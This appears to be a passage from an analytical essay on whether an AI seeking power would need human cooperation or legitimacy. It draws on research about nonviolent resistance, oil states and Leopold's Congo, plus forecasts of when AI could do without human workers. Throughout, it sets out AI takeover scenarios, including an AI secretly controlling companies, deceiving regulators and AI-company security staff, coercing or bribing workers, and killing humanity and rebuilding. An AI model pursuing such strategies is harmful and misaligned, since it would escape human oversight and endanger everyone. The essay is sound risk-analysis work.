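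An AI ruler might avoid this problem, because the machines might be copies of itself. If copies with the same goals flew Velland's drones, kept its accounts and ran its mine, the ruler would have no separate staff whose loyalty it had to secure. Weber mentioned a ruler without a staff as a theoretical possibility, and this would be a real example. But Davidson expects an automated army to consist of hundreds of different systems interacting in complicated ways, and thinks an AI company that secretly wanted to control them all might find it very hard. An AI with the same ambition would face much the same engineering problem, and might also have to win over AI systems with goals of their own.

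In other respects an AI would be worse placed than a president. A president can install loyal machines openly, on the grounds that the army has always obeyed its commander-in-chief, but Davidson thinks an AI company would have to hide what it was doing. Amodei similarly says that AI companies mainly lack "the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state", so many of the steps they would need to take towards autocracy would be illegal or at least very suspicious. An AI acting for itself would have even less standing than a company. It would have to work in secret or through someone who already held office, like the coup-plotting official in Forethought's story. So even if an AI could hold power without legitimacy, it might need someone else's legitimacy to gain power.

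An AI would also have more to automate than the president, because it cannot run without chips and electricity. Until machines could supply both, the people who made the chips and ran the power stations could threaten the AI's existence by going on strike. The president would survive such a strike, though he might lose office, and if his robots broke down, he could hire people again.

Safeguards like Anthropic's would also work differently against an AI than against a human dictator. If a human dictator ordered Claude to help him seize power, Claude's refusal could stop him, at least if he had no other AI to use. If an AI were trying to seize power, its own scruples would already have failed or never existed, so any refusal would have to come from other systems whose help it needed.

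### Needing legitimacy and wanting it

If its premises are true, the automation argument shows that an agent with enough machines does not need legitimacy to hold power. Legitimacy could still have value to that agent, because an agent may want something it does not need.

Even with every job in Velland automated, the president still has reasons to want the islanders to accept him. He can send drones to break up a crowd, but if people think he has a right to rule, the crowd may never gather. Davidson told AXRP that even a president with a robot army would probably use no more force than he needed, making protesters go home rather than shooting them all, because it would be useful if people still saw his leadership as legitimate.

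Willing people might also be useful to him in other ways. The third premise is only that machines can replace people, and a machine that can do a job may still do it worse or at greater cost. If a few hundred islanders inspect the mine's tunnels more cheaply than robots do, the president gains a little from their goodwill, though he could manage without it. He may also simply want people to think he is their rightful ruler, as many dictators seem to. Training could give an AI a similar wish.

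AI could also make legitimacy easier to get. Amodei fears that AI systems that knew people closely and worked on them for years could essentially brainwash many or most of them into any ideology. He points to people who have fallen in love with chatbots or become delusional after using them. These cases are weak evidence about what would happen to a whole population. Davidson recalled a Reddit experiment in which AI-written arguments ranked close to the most persuasive human ones, but changing a stranger's mind about one topic is much easier than getting a country to accept a new ruler. If Amodei is even partly right, though, an agent with no need for legitimacy might still acquire it, because doing so would take little effort and even a small benefit could justify it.

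The strong conclusion follows only if the agent also gains nothing from willing obedience and does not care what people think of it. Both conditions depend on the agent's goals and circumstances, so better robots would not guarantee either.

Even the weak conclusion would matter a great deal to the people of Velland. While the president needed the miners, they could demand an election with some hope of getting one, because a long strike would ruin him. Once he merely prefers a quiet island, a protest would require some drone flights and perhaps hurt his pride, and he will weigh that against the risk of losing an election. He might still allow one if he badly wanted to govern by consent, but the islanders could not punish him for changing his mind.

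## Evidence from rulers who needed their subjects less

Some real rulers have moved part of the way towards the position of Velland's imaginary president. A king with an oil field, for example, needs few taxpayers. If legitimacy matters only as a way to secure cooperation, as the automation argument holds, then rulers who depend less on their subjects should do less to win their acceptance. History allows a rough test of this prediction, which also assumes that rulers who do depend on people suffer when those people stop cooperating. This section starts with rulers of that kind.

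### Campaigns against dependent rulers

Sharp and Summy used theory and chosen cases to argue that rulers fall when people withdraw their help. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, nearly all of which aimed to bring down a government, end an occupation or secede. A campaign counted as a success if it achieved its stated aim within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent.

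The nonviolent campaigns did much better when soldiers and police defected. Stephan and Chenoweth recorded a defection only where security forces stopped carrying out orders on a large scale, and ignored individual deserters. They report that such defections made a nonviolent campaign 46 times more likely to succeed, while the effect on violent campaigns was not statistically significant. The figure of 46 is a ratio of odds. Leaving partial successes aside, a campaign with a 50 per cent chance of success without defections would have a chance of about 98 per cent with them. The estimate comes from only 94 nonviolent campaigns, so the exact number deserves little trust.

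Some soldiers probably defect because the campaign is already winning, much as they join coups they expect to succeed. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that their data do not track the order of events well enough to establish causes. Not every ruler who fell lost his army first. Large-scale defections occurred in about half of the successful nonviolent campaigns, and in many of the 1989 revolutions civilians and officials may have changed sides while the security forces did not.

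None of these people had to change their minds about the ruler's right to rule. Finlay points out in *Deconstructing Nonviolence and the War-Machine* that many of the methods Sharp recommended work by coercion rather than persuasion. The campaigns are therefore evidence that rulers need cooperation, but much weaker evidence that they need legitimacy to get it.

Other researchers have criticized the comparison between violent and nonviolent campaigns. A peaceful movement that the police crush in its first week may never be recorded, while a failed armed revolt usually kills enough people to be noticed. Fabrice Lehoucq found 13 South American campaigns missing from the data. Eleven of them were nonviolent, and only three of those had succeeded. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, reran the eight main statistical models from Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book and found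 that nonviolence had no significant effect in three of them. He then added simulated failures to one of the other models, built from real campaigns that the original analysis had dropped for lack of data. One extra failure was usually enough to make the effect insignificant. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, also find no clear basis for a large nonviolent advantage, though they do not conclude that nonviolence backfires.

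These criticisms seriously weaken the claim that peaceful methods beat violent ones, but they weaken the claim that rulers need cooperation less. Anisin (2020), in *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance*, added omitted cases and the whole nineteenth century, and still found that 48 per cent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 61 per cent of campaigns that used unarmed violence. Including the missing failures might even strengthen the link between defections and success, since a movement that lasts a week has rarely persuaded a regiment to disobey.

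Success has since become rarer. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, extended the data to 2019 and found that under 34 per cent of nonviolent campaigns and only 8 per cent of violent ones had succeeded since 2010. The Ash Center's Nonviolent Action Lab at Harvard reports that mass movements demanding democracy have failed in about 90 per cent of cases since 2010.

Chenoweth mostly blames the movements for this fall. At its peak, the average campaign drew 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s and 1.3 per cent after 2010. Organisers have also come to rely on demonstrations and neglect general strikes. A weekend march withdraws very little cooperation, so this explanation fits the view that rulers still need people. The automation argument would also predict such a fall if machines had already taken over much of the work of policing.

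According to the online magazine Waging Nonviolence (2017), Chenoweth thinks regimes have also become better at keeping elites loyal, dividing opposition movements and reinforcing their public claims to legitimacy. Rulers under threat evidently think those claims are worth some effort.

The data do not measure how much each ruler needed the people who rebelled, but one of Stephan and Chenoweth's case studies is about a ruler who needed them very little. In 1975 Indonesia invaded East Timor, which is rich in timber and offshore gas, and it later paid more than 100,000 Indonesians to settle there. By 1980 its army had destroyed the armed resistance, and nearly a third of the Timorese were dead. A strike by the survivors would have put little pressure on the Indonesian government.

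From 1988 the Timorese directed nonviolent protests at people whom Indonesia did need. They worked with Indonesian dissidents and climbed the fences of Western embassies to hold sit-ins. In 1991 soldiers fired on a funeral procession in Dili and killed more than 200 people. A British filmmaker recorded the shooting, and the next year the US Congress cut funding for Indonesian military training. The Timorese also had some luck when President Suharto fell in 1998, after a financial crisis wrecked the Indonesian economy. In a referendum the following year, almost 80 per cent of voters chose independence. Galtung's chain of nonviolence worked only because Indonesia still depended on some of the people the protests reached.

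### Oil revenue and accountability

A ruler with oil can do without most of his subjects' money. To collect an income tax, a government has to find out what millions of people earn and get them to pay a share of it, which costs much less if they pay without having to be forced. People who pay may ask for something in return, such as a parliament that controls the budget. Oil revenue comes from a few fields and from foreign buyers, so a government that lives on it can keep taxes low, which gives citizens less reason to ask how it spends the money. It can also use the revenue to buy off critics with jobs and subsidies, and to hire more police to suppress the rest.

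The political scientist Michael Ross tested this reasoning in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for differences in income and religion. The pattern held outside the Middle East and for other minerals. Ross found some support for both the explanation about taxes and spending and the one about repression.

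Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that comparing countries can mislead. Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil, and it was not a democracy before it produced oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they followed countries over time, with some records going back to 1800, and asked whether each became less democratic as its resource income grew. They found no such long-run effect, and some of their results suggested that resources helped democracy.

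Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that studying the whole period together obscures a change in the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Governments took far more of it after they nationalised the industry. When Andersen and Ross analysed the later period separately, they found that oil did hinder transitions to democracy. The reply is persuasive because the theory is about money that reaches the ruler, and profits kept by foreign companies could not make him less dependent on taxpayers.

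Even if oil and autocracy were firmly linked, the link would not show what causes it. *Tearing at the Seams?* (Von Knebel, 2026) offers a rival explanation, building on work by the political scientist Carles Boix. People who own mobile capital can threaten to take it abroad if voters tax them too heavily, but nobody can move an oil field. Elites who live off oil therefore have more to lose from democracy and resist it harder. On this account, oil states are undemocratic because their elites fear taxation, whether or not those elites need the citizens.

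Oil also leaves a ruler dependent on the people who pump it. When Iranian oil workers went on strike in the autumn of 1978, output fell from around six million barrels a day to about 1.5 million. The shah fled the country in January 1979, even though he had a large, well-equipped army.

### Why Gulf monarchs still buy acceptance

Gulf monarchs look after their citizens, even though the automation argument seems to predict that a monarch with enough oil will neglect them. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, citizens make up only about a tenth of the population and foreigners do most of the work. The rulers don't court people in proportion to the work they do. They give citizens well-paid government jobs, free health care and cheap electricity, while a Nepali builder who goes on strike risks deportation.

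This makes sense given what each group could do to the ruler. He would lose a great deal if every foreign worker stopped working at once, but he can deport the first few who try and replace them within weeks, so wages and threats are enough to keep the work going. He can't easily deport his citizens, who also staff the ministries and much of the officer corps and might rally behind a rival prince.

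Rulers spend more when citizens look restless. In early 2011, after protesters brought down the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt, King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia announced around $130 billion of new spending. The plans included half a million homes, 60,000 jobs in the interior ministry and extra money for the religious police. Meanwhile, the kingdom's senior clerics declared demonstrations un-Islamic.

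Religion and tradition are closer to legitimacy than cooperation bought with free housing is, and the Saudi monarchy has needed them in practice. In 1979 several hundred armed militants seized the Grand Mosque in Mecca and denounced the royal family as corrupt. Oil had paid for the weapons, but the government still wanted a religious justification for using them. Islamic tradition forbids fighting in the mosque, so the king obtained a ruling from senior clerics that permitted it before his forces launched a full assault.

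If a monarch spends on welfare and religion mainly to keep soldiers and officials loyal, his spending supports the automation argument, because robots would make it unnecessary. If he spends mainly to prevent riots, he would still have a reason to spend after automating everything, at least while buying acquiescence cost less than suppressing unrest. Gulf monarchs probably spend for both reasons, and they can afford to because they have so much oil and so few citizens. Von Knebel suggests that elites who no longer needed workers might keep providing basic services, as the Gulf states do, and that such autocracies could be the most stable of all.

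Bahrain comes closest to showing what a ruler can do with enforcers who have no ties to the protesters. Its Sunni monarchy has long recruited Sunnis from Pakistan and elsewhere into the forces that police its mostly Shia citizens. In 2011 those forces crushed a mass nonviolent movement while Saudi troops guarded key sites. A foreign policeman still has to be willing to do the job, but he has no relatives among the protesters and may lose his right to live in the country if he refuses. Bahrain has much less oil money than Qatar to spend on its citizens, and loyal police partly compensated for that.

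### The Congo Free State

King Leopold II of Belgium ruled the Congo Free State as his personal possession from 1885 to 1908 and never went there. He wanted its ivory and then its wild rubber. Soldiers and company guards held women hostage until the men of their village brought in enough rubber. They also flogged people who fell short and burned villages that refused. Some officers required soldiers to bring back a severed hand for each cartridge they used, to prove they had not wasted ammunition. Historians disagree about how many people died, but many estimates run into the millions.

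The people who gathered rubber under these conditions did so out of fear, and hardly any of them can have thought Leopold had a right to it. Leopold depended heavily on their labour because he had no other way to harvest vines scattered through a vast forest, but he made almost no attempt to win the gatherers over. The Congo is therefore a strong counterexample to the idea that a ruler who needs people's work must also seek their acceptance. He may not have to if he has enough reliable enforcers.

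Leopold's enforcers were not entirely reliable. His army, the Force Publique, had about 19,000 men at its largest. Most were African soldiers under white officers, and many of these soldiers were conscripts. The garrison at Luluabourg mutinied in 1895, and a bigger mutiny followed in 1897. Some rebels held out for years. Leopold also needed porters to carry supplies, chiefs to provide workers, and armed guards to watch the rubber gatherers. He kept enough of these people working through pay, plunder and punishment.

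King Leopold II of Belgium spent heavily on legitimacy in Europe and America rather than in the Congo. The United States and the European powers recognised his claim to the Congo in 1884 and 1885, after he had promised free trade and an end to the slave trade. The Belgian parliament lent him money. When the journalist E. D. Morel and the British consul Roger Casement exposed the atrocities, Leopold paid for a press campaign to defend himself. The campaign failed, and in 1908 he had to hand the colony over to Belgium.

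Leopold's choices fit a refined version of the prediction, in which rulers seek acceptance from people who can hurt them and are hard to coerce. Foreign governments could take the Congo from him. Rubber gatherers could run into the forest, but Leopold's men might then kill their families.

### Mass armies and industrial labour

The same reasoning may explain much of modern democracy. Kulveit and colleagues share the view that states built schools and extended rights because they needed workers and soldiers, and von Knebel reviewed the research behind it. Rulers could raise large armies more easily if they offered political rights in exchange, and most European laws on universal suffrage date from around major wars. Wars also required higher taxes, and taxpayers demanded the vote in return.

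Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, puts more weight on unrest. European elites gave up wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries to prevent riots and strikes, which endangered their lives and stopped their factories. In Carvalho's worst case, automation removes this pressure, and elites dismantle public education, health care and pensions. Wealthy families might even convert a car factory to make household robots and withdraw from the market altogether, leaving the state with little to tax. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely extreme.

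History gives this account some support, but dependence alone did not bring democracy. Feudal lords, as Carvalho observes, depended on peasants to grow their food, but the peasants did not get the vote. The Soviet Union and Nazi Germany needed millions of soldiers and factory workers but held no free elections. India, by contrast, adopted universal suffrage when it had a volunteer army and most of its people were farmers.

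Peasants had no easy way to act together. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, a forum essay, points out that industry brought large numbers of workers into cities, where they could form unions and strike. The essay also concedes that scholars have no single accepted theory of what caused democracy. Von Knebel's review cannot supply one, partly because it concentrates on transitions that rulers started or assisted and sets revolutions aside. He also warns that the samples are small and that there are many confounding factors. He notes a gap in the argument about schools as well. Educating a workforce takes decades to produce benefits, and those benefits go to every employer, so no single factory owner had much reason to want it.

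People have sometimes kept their rights after losing the leverage that may have helped win them. The United States ended the draft in 1973 and Germany suspended conscription in 2011, and nobody lost the vote. Pensioners neither fight nor work, but governments court them because they turn out at elections. People can use the rights they already have to defend those rights. But both governments still needed most of their citizens to work and pay taxes, so these examples are weak evidence of what would happen if a government needed neither. Governments' dependence on their citizens probably helped people gain the vote, and democratic institutions might protect people for some time after that dependence ended.

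### Rulers who still needed someone

All of these rulers relied on people who could refuse. The Saudi king needed soldiers who would fight in a mosque, the shah needed oil workers, and Leopold needed conscripts, who sometimes mutinied. None of these cases shows how a ruler behaves when he needs nobody. Some of the rulers' spending on monuments and ceremonies may also have served their vanity, which an AI might not share.

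Extending the trend from these rulers to one with no human helpers would also be risky. A ruler who needs fewer people may find each of them harder to replace, as Velland's president found with his drone technicians. In Iran, a tiny fraction of the population cut off most of the country's oil. A ruler's dependence on people could therefore stay high until only a few hundred specialists were left, then vanish once machines could do their jobs. Every ruler on record has needed at least that many people, so history may not show whether such a drop lies ahead.

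## The period before machines can replace human workers

The automation argument starts with an AI that already has machines to replace human workers, and omits how it would get them. An AI might be able to hack banks, run companies and outwit governments years before it could mine copper, make chips or keep a power station running without human help. If it tried to take power during those years, it would depend on people at least as much as any king. The transition period runs from when an AI can first contend for power until it can do without people. The strength of this first reply to the automation argument depends on how long that period lasts and on what the AI would have to do to keep people working in the meantime.

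### What self-sufficiency requires

In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, defines the end of this period as the point when AI systems become self-sufficient. She means that they and their machines could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely after every human had died.

To do without human workers, an AI would need robots to maintain the power supply and the buildings that house its chips. To make new chips, the robots would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch circuits on them. To keep growing, they would have to find new materials and sources of power as the old ones ran short.

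An AI that knew how to do all this would also need machines to do it. If people still built and maintained the power stations, an AI that understood the stations perfectly might have no robots in place to take over when the people were gone. Cotra doubts that this gap between ability and use would last more than a couple of years, because AI companies and chip makers would race to automate. She also expects a time when nobody can tell whether AI is self-sufficient, because people still do odd jobs throughout the industry and it is unclear how replaceable they are.

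In another post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra sets out three thresholds, each defined by what would happen to an industry's output if people left. At present every major industry would lose all its output. Combine harvesters do most of the work of a harvest, but if nobody could farm, they would stand idle and we would starve. An industry reaches *adequacy* when machines alone could produce something. It reaches *parity* when losing the people would reduce output less than losing the AI would. At *supremacy*, output would rise if the people left. Chess has already reached supremacy, since a person who teams up with a chess program can do no better than accept its moves.

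Velland's copper mine can illustrate all three, with invented figures for the tonnes of copper it produces each day.

| Stage | People and AI | AI alone | People alone | Change if people leave | Change if AI leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 100 | 0 | 50 | −100% | −50% |
| Adequacy | 120 | 6 | 50 | −95% | −58% |
| Parity | 200 | 80 | 50 | −60% | −75% |
| Supremacy | 400 | 420 | 50 | +5% | −88% |

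The two losses in each row don't add up to 100 per cent, because people and machines make each other more productive. The mine reaches adequacy when AI alone can produce anything, parity when AI alone can produce more than people alone could, and supremacy when AI alone can produce more than people and AI can together.

A strike at the adequacy stage would cut the mine's copper output by 95 per cent. That would ruin Velland's president, who sells copper to pay for everything else. An AI that needed copper only for its own repairs might manage on six tonnes a day. Miners therefore lose the power to destroy an AI ruler once machines reach adequacy, but they can make it much poorer until supremacy, and it might make concessions to avoid that.

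An AI would need adequacy in every industry it relied on, and each industry would have to produce enough to replace what wore out. Suppose the world's plants made ten million AI chips a year with human workers and half a million without them. If each chip lasted seven years, the AI could keep 3.5 million running. If it had started with 20 million, it would lose most of its computing power as the total fell to that level.

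Cotra thinks AI research is already very close to adequacy, though companies may not notice when it gets there, because none would hand its research to an AI that could barely do it. She guesses that AI research could reach supremacy within about five years. The resulting systems would learn physical skills from far less data than today's AI needs, and the main remaining task would be building enough robots for them to control. If she is right, the transition period could be short, because the progress that made AI dangerous would soon make it self-sufficient.

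### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. She defended this forecast in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long covered robots and self-driving cars. Lee's median forecast was 50 years. He gave it a less than 10 per cent chance of happening within 20 years and a 10 or 20 per cent chance of never happening.

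They disagree more about robots than about AI's intelligence. Lee said he wouldn't be surprised if AI became clever enough within ten years, but he doubted it would have enough robots. If both guesses are right, for about 40 years an AI could have the intelligence to run an economy but still need people to do much of the physical work.

Lee's first concern was hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it, which is much harder for robots than dancing. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers lack even the sensors to record what fingers feel, so they cannot collect the data to train a robot's touch. She also gave the usual answer, that robots could make up for poor touch with other sensors, as self-driving cars make up for poor vision with lidar and radar. Cotra suspected that robots are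 limited more by their software than by their hardware. If so, better software could make existing robots much more useful.

Lee later conceded that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks if people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs. His more serious remaining objection is that robots need repairs. A human body can work for 30 years, and a cut finger heals. A robot whose elbow motor wears out every week has to keep going back to the factory for someone to fix.

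Lee's main evidence was Starship, a company that makes small robots that deliver lunch along pavements. He saw them working well six years earlier and expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since, but the robots still aren't everywhere, and Lee couldn't say exactly why. He suspected that repairs cost too much for a business with thin margins. This is better evidence about businesses than about rulers, because an AI that needed robots to survive would build them even at a loss.

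Lee thought it would take another 10 to 20 years to get from a robot that could do everything a person can to 100 million or a billion cheap ones. Cotra replied that once a good robot exists and output is doubling every year, forecasters should extrapolate the trend, as they do for solar panels. Lee accepted that for manufacturing, but thought nobody could predict when robots would become reliable enough to be worth manufacturing. Ten years earlier, Waymo's self-driving software had handled 99 per cent of cases correctly, but it was very hard to predict how long the remaining errors would take to fix.

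Lee also asked what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left their machines and textbooks behind. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because so much of the knowledge, such as which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong, is in the workers' heads. Cotra answered that AI companies would already have trained their systems on this knowledge, because automating chip production is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the rest by trial and error. The first answer assumes that the experts cooperate. Technicians who didn't want to train their replacements could refuse, or do it badly, while they were still needed.

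Cotra also described how a superintelligent AI might avoid needing robots by directing laboratory research that produced tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee thought these machines might take decades to develop. This is the hardest part of either forecast to check, because no current trend can be used to measure progress towards such machines.

### How many people an AI would need

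An AI could need people for physical work long after it had stopped needing their expertise. Cotra asked Lee to imagine an AI directing unskilled workers who wore cameras and earpieces. Lee agreed that this would be possible at least a decade before robots could replace people cost-effectively, though he hoped the workers wouldn't put up with it. He and Cotra disagreed about how many workers the AI would need.

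Cotra thought a few thousand people might be enough if millions of robots did everything else. Lee thought it would take many more, perhaps tens of millions, because the remaining jobs are scattered around the world. Someone has to climb a telephone pole to replace a cable or squeeze through a crawl space to connect one. A mine in Chile that automated 99 per cent of its work would still need someone there for the last 1 per cent.

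Neither of them had counted how many people it takes to sustain today's AI systems. Cotra guessed tens of millions, and wanted someone to map the whole industry and track how the number changes. She argued that the number matters for takeover because an AI that needs only hundreds or thousands of people might get by with a small group it has coerced or who have willingly changed sides.

### What robots can do now

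Robot production has been growing about as fast as Cotra's forecast requires. Jean-Stanislas Denain and Yann Rivière of the research group Epoch AI estimated that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and were doubling output every six months. That trend has continued. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the market research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 shipped in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. *What is a humanoid robot?* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026) gives another firm's estimate of 16,500 for the third quarter, about four and a half times as many as a year earlier.

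If output kept doubling at that rate, it would reach about 75 million humanoids in 2031, but Denain and Rivière warn in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026) that growth from such a small base is a poor guide. Each humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into a slower, stronger movement. Even if every reducer went into humanoids, the present supply would be enough for only about 500,000 a year. If demand jumped at the end of 2027 because robots could suddenly do most manual work, Denain and Rivière think factories could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

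By one estimate, building factories that could make 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 40,000 construction workers, and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000 staff, not counting the people who make the parts. Robots could eventually take over these jobs too, but an AI that wanted a robot workforce would first have to get people to build it.

Evidence about what robots can do fits Lee's view better. IDC estimates that about 70 per cent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and data-collection centres. About 30 per cent went to real work, up from 16 per cent in 2025. At a BMW plant in South Carolina, humanoids loaded sheet-metal parts for 11 months before their maker retired them. A robot called Digit has been carrying plastic boxes around warehouses and factories for nearly three years. At one company's sites it moved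 about 25,000 boxes with roughly 98 per cent accuracy, which suggests about 500 mistakes that people presumably had to correct.

Robots still struggle to handle soft materials. *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (People's Daily Online, 2026) describes separating two pieces of fabric as a demanding test, because a robot must grip the cloth firmly enough to hold it without distorting it.

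Companies' plans for the next few years are mostly modest. GXO, a large warehouse operator, wants up to 1,000 humanoids over four years if trials go well (Robotics & Automation News, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, 2026). The consultancy Gartner, which Sellers also cites, expects fewer than 20 companies to have humanoids in regular production work in factories or supply chains by 2028. Tesla is more ambitious, though Elon Musk has told investors it will take at least a year to reach its target of 20,000 robots a week. That is about a million a year, roughly twice as many as the current supply of reducers allows, according to Epoch's figures.

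A shortage of people is limiting how fast AI companies can build data centres. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, warns in *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge* that too few skilled tradespeople in the right places could delay construction and leave expensive equipment idle. In its high-growth scenario, the United States would have to expand apprenticeships by at least half by 2030.

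Self-sufficient AI is still possible by 2036, since ten years of rapid doubling would transform the industry. But an AI that tried to take power in the next year or two would need a very large number of people to keep working.

### Whether an early attack would be suicidal

Some accounts of AI takeover end with the AI killing everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, has said that losing to a powerful AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. Jeffrey Heninger replied in a post for the research group AI Impacts that if everyone died suddenly in a society much like today's, the AI would probably die too.

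Without human workers to repair them, power stations would stop as their parts failed. Heninger estimates that AI chips last about five to seven years, and replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. Only a few companies can do each step, and their engineers learn much of what they know through apprenticeship and experience.

A superintelligent AI might work out how to do these jobs itself. But unless it tested its skills first, its future would depend on unproven abilities, and Heninger thinks people could easily catch it testing them. A chip plant is much harder for an AI to hide than its intentions. The AI could also try to enslave or persuade the workers it needed, but they are numerous and spread around the world, so winning them over would be harder than winning over a small group it had picked.

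In his post *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, Heninger limits the argument to AI with long-term goals, since an AI that didn't care about the future might not mind dying. Readers argued that an AI clever enough to kill everyone would probably also see that it needed them, and would wait. It might bargain with people, or keep some of them working for generations because that was the most efficient way to expand. One reader worried more about an AI just capable enough to wreck civilisation and too foolish to foresee that nobody would be left to maintain it.

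Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks an AI could recover from a very small base. He imagines that all humans are dead and one chip is running an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, with a solar panel and two robots it controls. The robots collect more chips and panels from empty houses, and each chip runs another copy of the AI. They build more robots from spare parts. Solar panels last about 30 years, and Byrnes thinks chips could last for decades if the AI kept them cool and free of dust, much longer than Heninger assumes. Learning to make new chips would take a long time, but with no humans left, the AI would not need to hurry.

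Byrnes also thinks the AI could make chips with a much simpler supply chain than ours, which companies have designed to keep costs down. For example, it could use machines that draw circuits with a beam of electrons. These are far easier to build than the most advanced chipmaking machines in use now, but they are so slow that no company could compete by using them. An AI with enough land and time could make up for their slowness by building millions of them.

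The main objection is that machines that scavenge parts still depend on the industry that made those parts. If that industry collapsed, the electricity grid would fail within days or weeks. A robot assembled from old car parts would probably be clumsier than the robot that built it, so successive generations might wear out before any could make a chip. An AI with its own solar panels wouldn't need the grid, and one critic who had relied on the grid argument conceded that such an AI could rebuild, though painfully and slowly. The argument about deteriorating robots is harder to dismiss, because nobody has built a robot that can make another from scrap.

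Much then depends on how many chips it takes to run a capable AI. If one is enough, as Byrnes assumes, every computer the robots find adds a worker. If controlling one robot takes thousands, the robots might run out of salvageable chips before they learn to make more.

If Byrnes is right that an AI could rebuild from scraps, an early attack would be less obviously suicidal, but the AI would still have little reason to prefer one. It would lose an industry that makes chips by the million and be left with a few robots searching through houses. An AI that could wait would do better to keep people at work until machines could replace them. Byrnes's own account of how an AI might take over begins with it hiring, bribing, persuading, threatening and tricking people all over the world.

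### Getting people to work without legitimacy

Many of the workers an AI needed might want only their usual pay. A technician at a chip plant in Taiwan works for a salary and may not know or care who buys the chips, even if the buyer is a company that an AI secretly controls.

But money depends on other people's acceptance. The technician can spend his salary only because banks and shops honour it, and the company can buy chips only because courts and governments recognise its property. An AI working through that company would rely on the legitimacy of institutions run by humans. If people discovered what the AI was doing, a government could freeze its accounts and ban people from working for it. Paying people would therefore be most useful to an AI that was still hidden, or that already had a government's support.

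Deception has similar limits. The Planned Obsolescence post that defined self-sufficient AI says an AI might become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people, perhaps in secret. The AI would hardly have to lie to most workers, because their jobs would look the same as before. But it would have to deceive the people watching for signs of a takeover, such as regulators and security staff at AI companies, until it no longer needed the workers. That would be much easier if the AI needed them for two years rather than 40.

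Fear may work badly on skilled people. It can keep a miner digging because a guard can see whether he is digging, but a frightened engineer can set a machine slightly wrong, and the guard won't know until the chips fail. An AI watching through the engineer's camera might catch the error if it understood the machine as well as he did. So it could supervise people closely in the jobs it had mastered, but would have to trust them in the jobs where it still needed their knowledge. Threatening a whole population would also take a large force, which the AI might not yet have.

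The number of workers affects all three methods. An AI that needed 1,000 people could pay each of them a fortune, or choose people who wanted it to win. If Lee is right that it would need tens of millions, it would also need farmers to feed them, doctors to treat them and people to keep order. In effect it would need a functioning society, which would rely partly on what Levi calls quasi-voluntary compliance. An AI could try to create that kind of willing obedience, but keeping an existing government in place would probably be easier, since people already accept it.

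An AI that took power before machines could replace human workers would need human cooperation, and would probably need legitimacy too if it ruled openly over many people for many years. The legitimacy might belong to a president or company acting for the AI. If the transition were short, or the AI needed only a few people, it might get their cooperation through money and lies.

### The data-centre votes of November 2026

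People can obstruct AI even if they don't work for it. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states on 3 November 2026. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down an extra review of industrial projects. In Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, residents removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported it. In an NBC News exit poll, 76 per cent of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

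Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that several Ohio data center bans passed with more than 70 per cent of the vote. Citizens, rather than elected officials, started more than half of the measures, according to Mahoney's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

A company that loses a vote in one town can build in another, but some restrictions cover whole states. Long and Webb (2026) report in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* that New York had announced a one-year moratorium on new data centres by July. In September, Texas told its environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for them. Stanciuc cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that about 45 per cent of planned American capacity is in states likely to restrict data centres.

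Voters objected mostly to how data centres would affect them. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, lists worries about water, electricity, noise and land use. Few of these worries concern anybody's right to rule, so the votes are better evidence that AI companies need acquiescence than that they need legitimacy.

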